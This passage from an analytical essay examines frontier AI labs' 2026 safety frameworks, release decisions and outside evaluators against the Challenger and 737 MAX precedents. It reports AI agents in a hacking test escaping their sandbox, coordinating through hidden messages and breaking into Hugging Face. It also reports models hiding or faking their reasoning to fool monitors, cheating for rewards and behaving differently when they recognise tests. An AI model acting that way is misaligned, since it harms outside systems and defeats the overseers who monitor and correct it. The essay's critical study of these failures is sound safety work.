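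Anthropic was close to that point in February 2026, when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.6. Under its rules at the time, once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold. But it added that confidently ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

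Subjective assessment can be useful, because someone who works with a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses. But most people with that experience work for the company that wants to release the model, and an outsider can't repeat their judgment as they could repeat a test. Besides using such judgment, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its previous one, Opus 4.5. In this case, doubt about a test result led to more safety work, whereas doubt about Challenger's seals had become a reason to launch.

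Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the rules. The version in force in July has no threshold for entry-level research. A model now crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major reason. Anthropic still addresses its earlier concern through a separate threshold for sabotage, which applies once AI systems have enough independence and access to sensitive work to make serious sabotage plausible.

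Anthropic revised the research threshold again in April and July. The July revision addressed the case where AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI brings it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace, but the second test is not met. Anthropic reasons that progress might continue at the same rate in that case, and says it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That makes sense if the threshold has only that purpose, but it also helps determine when Anthropic must get an outside review and when its promises to delay a model apply, so a stricter test can postpone both.

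AI models may also help produce the evidence about themselves. A laboratory short of time has an incentive to use its best model to write tests, fix faulty ones and analyse the results, and that model may well be the one under review. This would break NASA's principle that nobody should grade their own work. Even without bad intentions, a model that misunderstood a task could write a test with the same misunderstanding and then pass it.

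Anthropic expects this problem to grow. It warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends that laboratories then apply very high standards of proof and consider whether much of the key evidence is suspect. Yet a laboratory could face the same problem long before its models can replace its research staff, because debugging a test takes far less skill. Having people or an older model recheck a sample of the work would reduce the risk, but would use some of the time the laboratory was trying to save.

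### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 allows it to change its safety requirements because of what a competitor does. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it has to meet several other conditions:

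- OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, another company's refusal to give the same help does little to reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version overall as having "stronger requirements".

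The argument is strongest when the two models are equally capable and equally easy to obtain. It is weaker if the rival's model is expensive, or if its maker might withdraw it. A second dangerous model also gives attackers another chance to find one that works. The company that wants to release the model also decides whether the overall risk has gone up.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful laboratory, but the least careful laboratory's standards still determine how far OpenAI can lower its own. If two laboratories had this clause and a third with almost no safeguards released a dangerous model, the first two could lower their standards to just above the third's without breaking their own rules. The public would then be less safe than if both had kept their original standards.

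The requirement to announce the change is valuable because outsiders rarely learn when a company has relaxed a safety review. But it may not cover every case, because the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore make an ordinary approval easier without OpenAI formally using the clause or announcing a change.

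### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI explains. It ended that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

Anthropic describes the old promise as a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what every laboratory does. If a careful laboratory stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen, but it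 changed the rule in advance because it thought the situation likely.

The old promise had always been somewhat flexible. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to take interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level if it could not introduce the required safeguards immediately. The company could also change the list of safeguards. In May 2025 it dropped the requirement that one set of security measures protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the dangers in question did not depend on an employee stealing the model.

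Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. They apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
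| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Too little information to tell | No automatic delay; Anthropic uses its best judgment |

The promise to delay is therefore weakest when a careless rival is close behind, which is also when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. The shuttle programme's fixed requirement was supposed to hold however much NASA wanted to launch, whereas Anthropic's requirement to delay depends on the state of the race. Anthropic would answer that this is deliberate, because stopping does little good if a more reckless company takes the lead.

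That answer rests on two assumptions that are hard to test. The first is that Anthropic can judge its rivals' secret work correctly, though it admits it will often lack the information to do so. The second is that its continued presence makes the world safer. Every leading laboratory can believe this about itself, but they can't all be right. Still, keeping a promise could be a serious mistake if it handed the lead to a worse company, and Anthropic was open about making the change.

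Critics objected to the broken promise as well as the reasoning. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. A company has that freedom without a policy. The original pledge was valuable because it limited what executives could decide once a release date was close.

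The new policy does make it harder to justify a decision by pointing to a rival. If a comparison with other companies' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the company also judges that the risk from the industry as a whole is high, it must explain in the report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

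## May to December 2026: missed warnings, withheld releases and outside evaluators

AI laboratories' own rules deal mainly with the decision to release a model, but the best-known failure of 2026 happened during a safety test. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By then, people at OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble for more than six weeks.

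### Signs that did not stop the test

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment that should have kept the agents off the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. The dates below come from the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August.

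| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in OpenAI's research environment used the internet without permission | An internal team saw some instances |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | The responders, and the on-call staff, who advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | An internal software service failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | The responders, who took the service offline and rebuilt it |
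| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | The report names nobody who approved this |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data | Still nobody |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved | The responders, then senior executives |

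OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so staff may have found it hard to tell a real breach from the exercise. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. NASA had a similar difficulty with O-ring erosion, which Marshall did not class as an anomaly. Project managers therefore did not log it in the system meant to warn the head of the shuttle programme.

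The responders did much more in early July, when they closed the weaknesses they had found and reported them to the company that makes the software. But the tests restarted two days after the responders had found an intruder in control of an internal service, and on 8 July agents got back onto the internet by another route. Restarting the tests was a safety decision, yet it lacked most parts of a sign-off. The report mentions no requirement that the repaired environment had to meet and no independent reviewer.

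In July, the leaders responsible for incident response also did not know that agents had been leaving each other messages and sharing what they learned, or understand why the messages mattered. This communication was how a large number of agents later came to work together. An internal team had seen some of the messages in May, and the responders had found them on 27 June. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone hid them, so this looks like structural secrecy.

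ExploitGym's creators thought some of the test's tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Someone who checked the tasks beforehand might have removed many of the unsolved ones, though automated testing is supposed to save that kind of slow human work.

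Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In a 91-page analysis, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and 700 had joined the attack. METR praised OpenAI for handing over some 1,300 transcripts and letting it talk to staff. But the period under investigation began on the day the tests resumed, so the sighting in May, the advice in June and the reasons for the restart are known mainly from OpenAI's account.

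### The employees who asked for more monitoring

On 29 September, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the article's full text in DT Next. The employees said no extra security measures followed. The Straits Times also ran the article, under the title *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

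This is the closest evidence from AI laboratories to a manager citing a deadline as the reason for turning down a safety request. But the two employees are anonymous, and although the reporters saw messages containing the warnings, it is unclear from the article whether they also saw the executives' replies or relied on the employees' memory of them. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed to its readers.

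Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development. The article reports no response from him to what the executives wrote to the two employees.

Even if the employees' account is accurate, it does not show that a deadline caused the breach. An experimental research model did most of the damage. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product but played a smaller part.

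A release date could still have mattered indirectly. If executives limited monitoring so that commercial models would ship on time, an experimental model running in the same environment would have had the same limited monitoring. This is plausible, but neither OpenAI's report nor the Times article establishes it. The article does not specify which models the employees were worried about.

The two accounts also describe different failures. The executives had received a general warning that monitoring was inadequate, while the leaders handling incidents lacked specific facts that other staff had seen. A better reporting system might have solved the second problem but would not have helped with the first, because that warning did reach people with the power to act. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of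 the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

In November the state of California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents involving a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are one side's allegations, but if the case goes ahead, it could reveal internal records that OpenAI did not show to METR and Redwood.

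Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and now a critic of the company, told the Times that the trouble was partly specific to OpenAI because of its poor security and careless training, but that other companies were not much better.

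### A 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August report also set out new rules for stopping a test. The company was extending its automated monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning and checks its actions, to training and testing. Staff now get calls at any hour about the most serious alerts. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

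Under the new rule, a run should stop unless somebody shows that it can safely continue. In June, a run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI also promised to settle who may pause work, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that this had been unclear in July.

The rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common. Suppose a laboratory runs a million agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000 as serious. Staff would get ten false alarms a day, each of which could halt an expensive run. They would soon be tempted to clear alerts after a quick look, or to make the monitor less sensitive. A real alert would then look much like the hundreds before it, as each new foam strike did to shuttle managers.

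OpenAI says the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It made this judgment in hindsight, though, when it already knew what to look for. In September, OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and a search of older records found other cases that nobody had noticed at the time.

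### Pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI slowed down after the breach. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, although four days later it found another copy from the same family still running. In August it held back its next commercial model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this was a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

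In the Astra decision, OpenAI treated doubt as a reason to wait, a rule that NASA's managers had abandoned the night before Challenger's launch. The wait was short, and on 1 September the company confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and said it would soon release the model broadly. It would at first limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

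Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A share sale adds schedule pressure, since investors want growth and new products. It also gives a company a reason to avoid another public disaster, so its effect on the timing of a particular release isn't obvious.

In late September, after its new safeguards failed, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had just brought out. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised it to do and for telling them accurately what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up too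 easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up than earlier models. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind the Hugging Face breach to be highly persistent.

This is the clearest case of an AI laboratory finishing a model, reviewing it and deciding not to release it. But Jain's statement gives no score or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed. The decision was also easier because OpenAI already had Astra to sell, just as NASA could bring its Starliner astronauts home in another company's capsule. The announcement came a day before President Trump was due to meet the heads of several AI companies, when caution would have looked good.

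Anthropic has said less about its own delays. A spokesperson told Axios in November that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. Axios reports neither the model's name nor the length of the delay, so readers cannot judge how far the decision set the company back.

Developers can also slow down by releasing a model in stages. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners. The Information reported that Altman later told staff that GPT-5.6 would also go to a small group of partners first.

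A company may still use a model that it withholds from the public. In August Anthropic described a stronger unreleased system, Model 2, and said its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and other work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't plan to release. Such a model may never go through a full release review, even though staff use it every day.

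The head of Apollo Research had already called for earlier testing. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

### What insiders told Axios in November

On 24 November Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed. Others wanted to keep future models for internal use only, or to stop training new ones.

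Their concerns were partly technical. In training, models learn by trial and error to earn rewards, and more capable models are better at earning them by cheating. Monitoring has depended on models writing out their reasoning, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the monitor. If this is common, it weakens OpenAI's response in August, which centred on a system that relies heavily on reading what models write.

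Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Two dozen sources make it unlikely that a few disgruntled people invented the debate, and neither company denied in its reply that the debate exists. But the two laboratories employ thousands of people, so the article can't show how widespread the view is. It also gives no example of an executive overruling a specific safety objection to a release, so it is stronger evidence that its sources fear future decisions than that anyone has already made a bad one.

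Unlike their counterparts at NASA and Boeing, leaders at the AI labs were publicly saying much the same thing as the warnings, so they had evidently heard them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), these leaders believed they could not safely slow the race by themselves and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint.

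A former OpenAI safety employee wants AI companies to rely on safety experts from aviation and nuclear engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

### METR moves into Anthropic

In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a laboratory with continuing access to its models and staff. Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work.

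METR's team has six people. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the details of how Anthropic's models are built. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can then dispute the removal in public without revealing what was removed.

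UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on safety. An outsider who talks informally with the engineers has a better chance of hearing about something like the test pilot's slow response to MCAS, which no Boeing designee reported to the FAA.

METR has the highest of three levels of access, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more than SecureBio and can publish without permission.

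Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. Large banks have whole teams of inspectors, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank inspectors also work for the government, whereas METR came at Anthropic's invitation.

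A calculation supports Krell's concern about the number of evaluators. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sent about 70,000 messages. Six evaluators, each reading one message a minute for eight hours a day, would need about 24 working days to read them all. By comparison, the expert panel that reviewed Boeing's designees had 24 members to examine how one company managed one process.

METR will therefore need AI tools to do much of the reading. Anthropic has warned, according to Business Standard, that models used as judges may overlook harmful information and favour models from the same developer. In a benchmark Anthropic introduced in August, a model's judgments of safety research proposals matched those of experienced researchers only 60% of the time. An evaluator who used Claude to check Claude would need people to recheck a good part of the results.

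### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a separate task:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, covering training, testing, use inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning.
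- METR will look for bad behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, which is the trial-and-error stage of training.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining the quality of the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
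- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors have access that outside testers rarely had, including to unreleased models, saved checkpoints and training data. If a team with this access had been present in May, it might have noticed when the agents first accessed the internet.

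Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

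The limits on whom Apollo can talk to may matter most. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anybody else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee like the two who emailed executives about monitoring would therefore have to let the company know before telling Apollo.

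Apollo faces another limit on what it can publish. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also promised Apollo that it won't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours and should make an outright cover-up difficult, but readers would still not know what Apollo had been unable to confirm.

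In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but judges that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR proposed a broad survey of bad behaviour but got a single training run. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Hugging Face breach came mainly from such a model. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which makes Goodfire look more like a valued contractor than an independent reviewer.

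Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar objections. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside assessors bargain for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the assessors had to, given what Altman had already promised. All three had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, so they know the subject well, though they have a grievance. Zvi says OpenAI dismissed them over how they had shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. The dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell assessors.

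### Who chooses the evaluators and who can stop work

| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices across the company, apart from a few protected categories | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
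| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed questions, models, periods and staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour | Findings that don't concern internal-only models |

In all four cases the laboratory chose its evaluator. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It provides METR's six people with equipment and office space, and OpenAI provides Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power. Financial independence removes one source of pressure but not an evaluator's wish to be invited back.

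Neither company has announced that an evaluator can halt training or block a release. Unlike the Boeing employees who could legally withhold approval as designees, METR's staff work outside the companies they evaluate and have no such power. They influence decisions by publishing reports, which can take weeks or months to have an effect. Apollo Research itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such arrangements may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

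Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and OpenAI counts its four assessments towards the pledge. A company can therefore still meet the pledge with reviewers it has chosen and on terms it has negotiated.

OpenAI says the outside assessments complement its own safety cases, and it will show some of the documents to Transluce. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the builder, most effectively if the builder must finish it before training starts. Staff would then have to argue in advance that a run could be contained, instead of deciding during an alert whether to stop it. But OpenAI's own leaders still decide whether the argument is good enough, as they do with a release.

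### What was in place by December

METR was working inside Anthropic, and SecureBio was reviewing its chapter. OpenAI had signed agreements with its four assessors, but Apollo had not said when its team would start. Even if the assessors had started work the day they announced it, Transluce's six weeks would have lasted until about Christmas and Apollo's four months until mid-March 2027. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer study in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. Until then, OpenAI's assessors are examining its models, training and tests, but no outsider is checking how executives decide to approve a release. Business Standard reported in November that AI developers still did much of the safety testing themselves.

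## How far the precedents apply to AI

Writers on AI safety were drawing lessons from the 737 MAX within a year of the second crash. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) used Boeing's designees as an example of failed self-regulation. It noted that in fiscal year 2014 the FAA had overseen only 4% of the people in the supply chain who did certification work on its behalf. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and colleagues blamed the Challenger disaster on a launch culture that put the pace of flights ahead of safety, and argued that AI developers need a stronger safety culture.

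They also used Challenger to argue that a catastrophe doesn't require a competitor, because the space race had largely died down by 1986. Barkett and colleagues, writing in September 2026, use the same accident to show what pressure does to a safety review. The two readings are compatible, since NASA had set its own target of 24 flights a year. If a self-imposed target was enough to cause trouble, slowing the race between AI laboratories would not by itself remove the danger.

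Other writers treat these industries as models to copy. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a government approval process for advanced AI based on the FAA's certification of new aircraft. In *Reflections on safety* (on the OECD's AI site, 2024), a former spacecraft test engineer recommends SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for making sure that submarine hulls are sound. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the programme began in 1963. It lost the USS Scorpion in 1968, but the engineer says that submarine had not been certified, partly because of schedule pressure. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the Scorpion's overhaul to get it back to sea sooner.

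Barkett and colleagues give the fullest version of the warning. They examine Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and find four mechanisms common to all three: schedule pressure, false assurance from success, structural secrecy and weakened independent oversight. They chose these cases because the records are so good, so their study has the selection problem that comes from looking only at disasters. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review broadens the evidence, though researchers probably look for normalization of deviance mostly where they already suspect it.

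### Schedule pressure

Barkett and colleagues argue that commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China lead AI laboratories to treat safety work as something that slows them down. In their account, people who urge caution then have to persuade those who want speed, a shift they call "structurally identical" to the one at NASA.

Some of the best evidence of the pressure comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Before the model's release in February 2026, staff who were short of time used it to debug the tools for testing it. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post from 2026, quotes the system card's acknowledgement that a misaligned model, one whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended, could influence the tools meant to measure it. The post also says that nobody independently checked the repaired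 tools, though this is hard for an outsider to know.

In this case a deadline affected how staff prepared the tests, but there is no sign that anyone had to prove the model dangerous to stop its release. The claim that the burden of proof has reversed is the weakest step in the argument. Barkett and colleagues support it by citing four general works on AI competition. Three of these date from 2014 to 2018, before any laboratory had published a safety framework, so they can't document how laboratories decide on releases now. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra also counts against a complete reversal.

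### False assurance from success

When a laboratory releases a model and nothing goes wrong, people tend to conclude that both the model and its tests were sound. Barkett and colleagues think each uneventful release therefore makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) relays a similar argument by Johann Rehberger, who says companies that build AI into their products let a model's output trigger real actions with less and less human checking because "it worked last time".

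The best evidence about the laboratories themselves is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects most of their behaviour. One of its four supporting arguments is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such a problem unlikely in the current ones.

It is reasonable to count that experience as evidence, but it is hard to show that a laboratory gives it too much weight. Anthropic's other three arguments concern experiments in which training was designed to go wrong, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their behaviour. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Mulloy attached no such caution to the shuttle's 24 successful flights. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,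 METR questioned Anthropic's method but agreed that the risk was low.

### Structural secrecy

Barkett and colleagues argue that safety staff, product teams and executives at a large laboratory each see different information, and they point to researchers who left complaining that products came first. These departures are weak evidence of secrecy, because an executive can hear an objection, understand it and still reject it. The messages between OpenAI's agents are better evidence, because the leaders handling incidents did not know what other staff had already seen.

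In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) looked for the same mechanism in the notices that companies publish when they revise their safety frameworks. Eight of the revisions Zhu traced came with a notice, and together they contained 392 substantive changes. Readers could properly identify 36% of these changes from the notices. For another 34%, the notices mentioned only the general kind of commitment that had changed, and they did not indicate the remaining 30% at all.

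Zhu thinks the vague notices fit structural secrecy, because staff describe the themes they meant to revise and lose track of individual commitments. But companies failed to properly announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones, and structural secrecy does not explain that difference. Zhu prefers to explain it by *decoupling*, in which an organisation's public account of its rules comes to differ from what it does, so that it publicises additions more than loosening. Zhu does not conclude that this is deliberate, since the people who write the notices may simply be keen on the new measures.

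### Weakened oversight

Laboratories judge their own models, and at OpenAI even the committee that oversees these decisions belongs to the company's board. Barkett and colleagues add that people learn to assess advanced models mainly by building them, which widens the gap between laboratories and outsiders every year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says Boeing itself certified 96% of the MAX's parts, and concludes from this that AI auditors must be genuinely independent. But the percentage is a poor measure of the danger, because a designee's approval of MCAS matters more than the approval of a thousand ordinary brackets.

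The comparison with self-certification is sound. The claim that oversight has weakened is harder to defend, because the FAA had authority over Boeing and delegated part of it to the company, while AI laboratories have never needed a regulator's approval to release a model. Outsiders gained access in late 2026, when METR began working inside Anthropic. Oversight of AI is limited, but this evidence suggests it was growing.

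### A new model has no flight record

Challenger's last flight used much the same design as the shuttle's earlier flights, whereas each generation of AI model is a new system. By the same calculation as for the shuttle's 24 flights, ten releases without a catastrophe can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk as high as 26% per release. Even that figure is optimistic, because it depends on the 11th model resembling the first ten, when the laboratory has built it to be more capable. Once millions of people have used a model for months, its developer knows a good deal about how it normally behaves, but much less of that knowledge applies to the next model.

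Boeing provides a close precedent. According to Kroll and colleagues, it told regulators that MCAS had worked well on the KC-46 military tanker and that this was enough evidence for the MAX. The MAX's system differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences.

Because each model is new, the warning against trusting past success applies even more strongly to AI. Normalization of deviance is harder to apply to a model's faults, because engineers don't see the same fault recur the way they would if a spacecraft part came back with the same damage flight after flight. The concept still fits testing habits that a laboratory carries over from one model to the next, such as relying on checkpoints.

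### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model might recognise a test and behave differently, whereas an O-ring behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Daihatsu's crash tests were misleading because staff rigged them, but an AI model's test results could be misleading without any rigging by staff.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary sessions but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of the tests, testers need about 300 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. If it recognises 90% of them, testers need about 3,000. If it recognises every test, no number of sessions will reveal the problem. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

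This is another reason not to trust a clean result. But it also weakens the case for borrowing remedies from aerospace, because many of them amount to more time, more tests or more independent testers.

### Little to inspect and much to repeat

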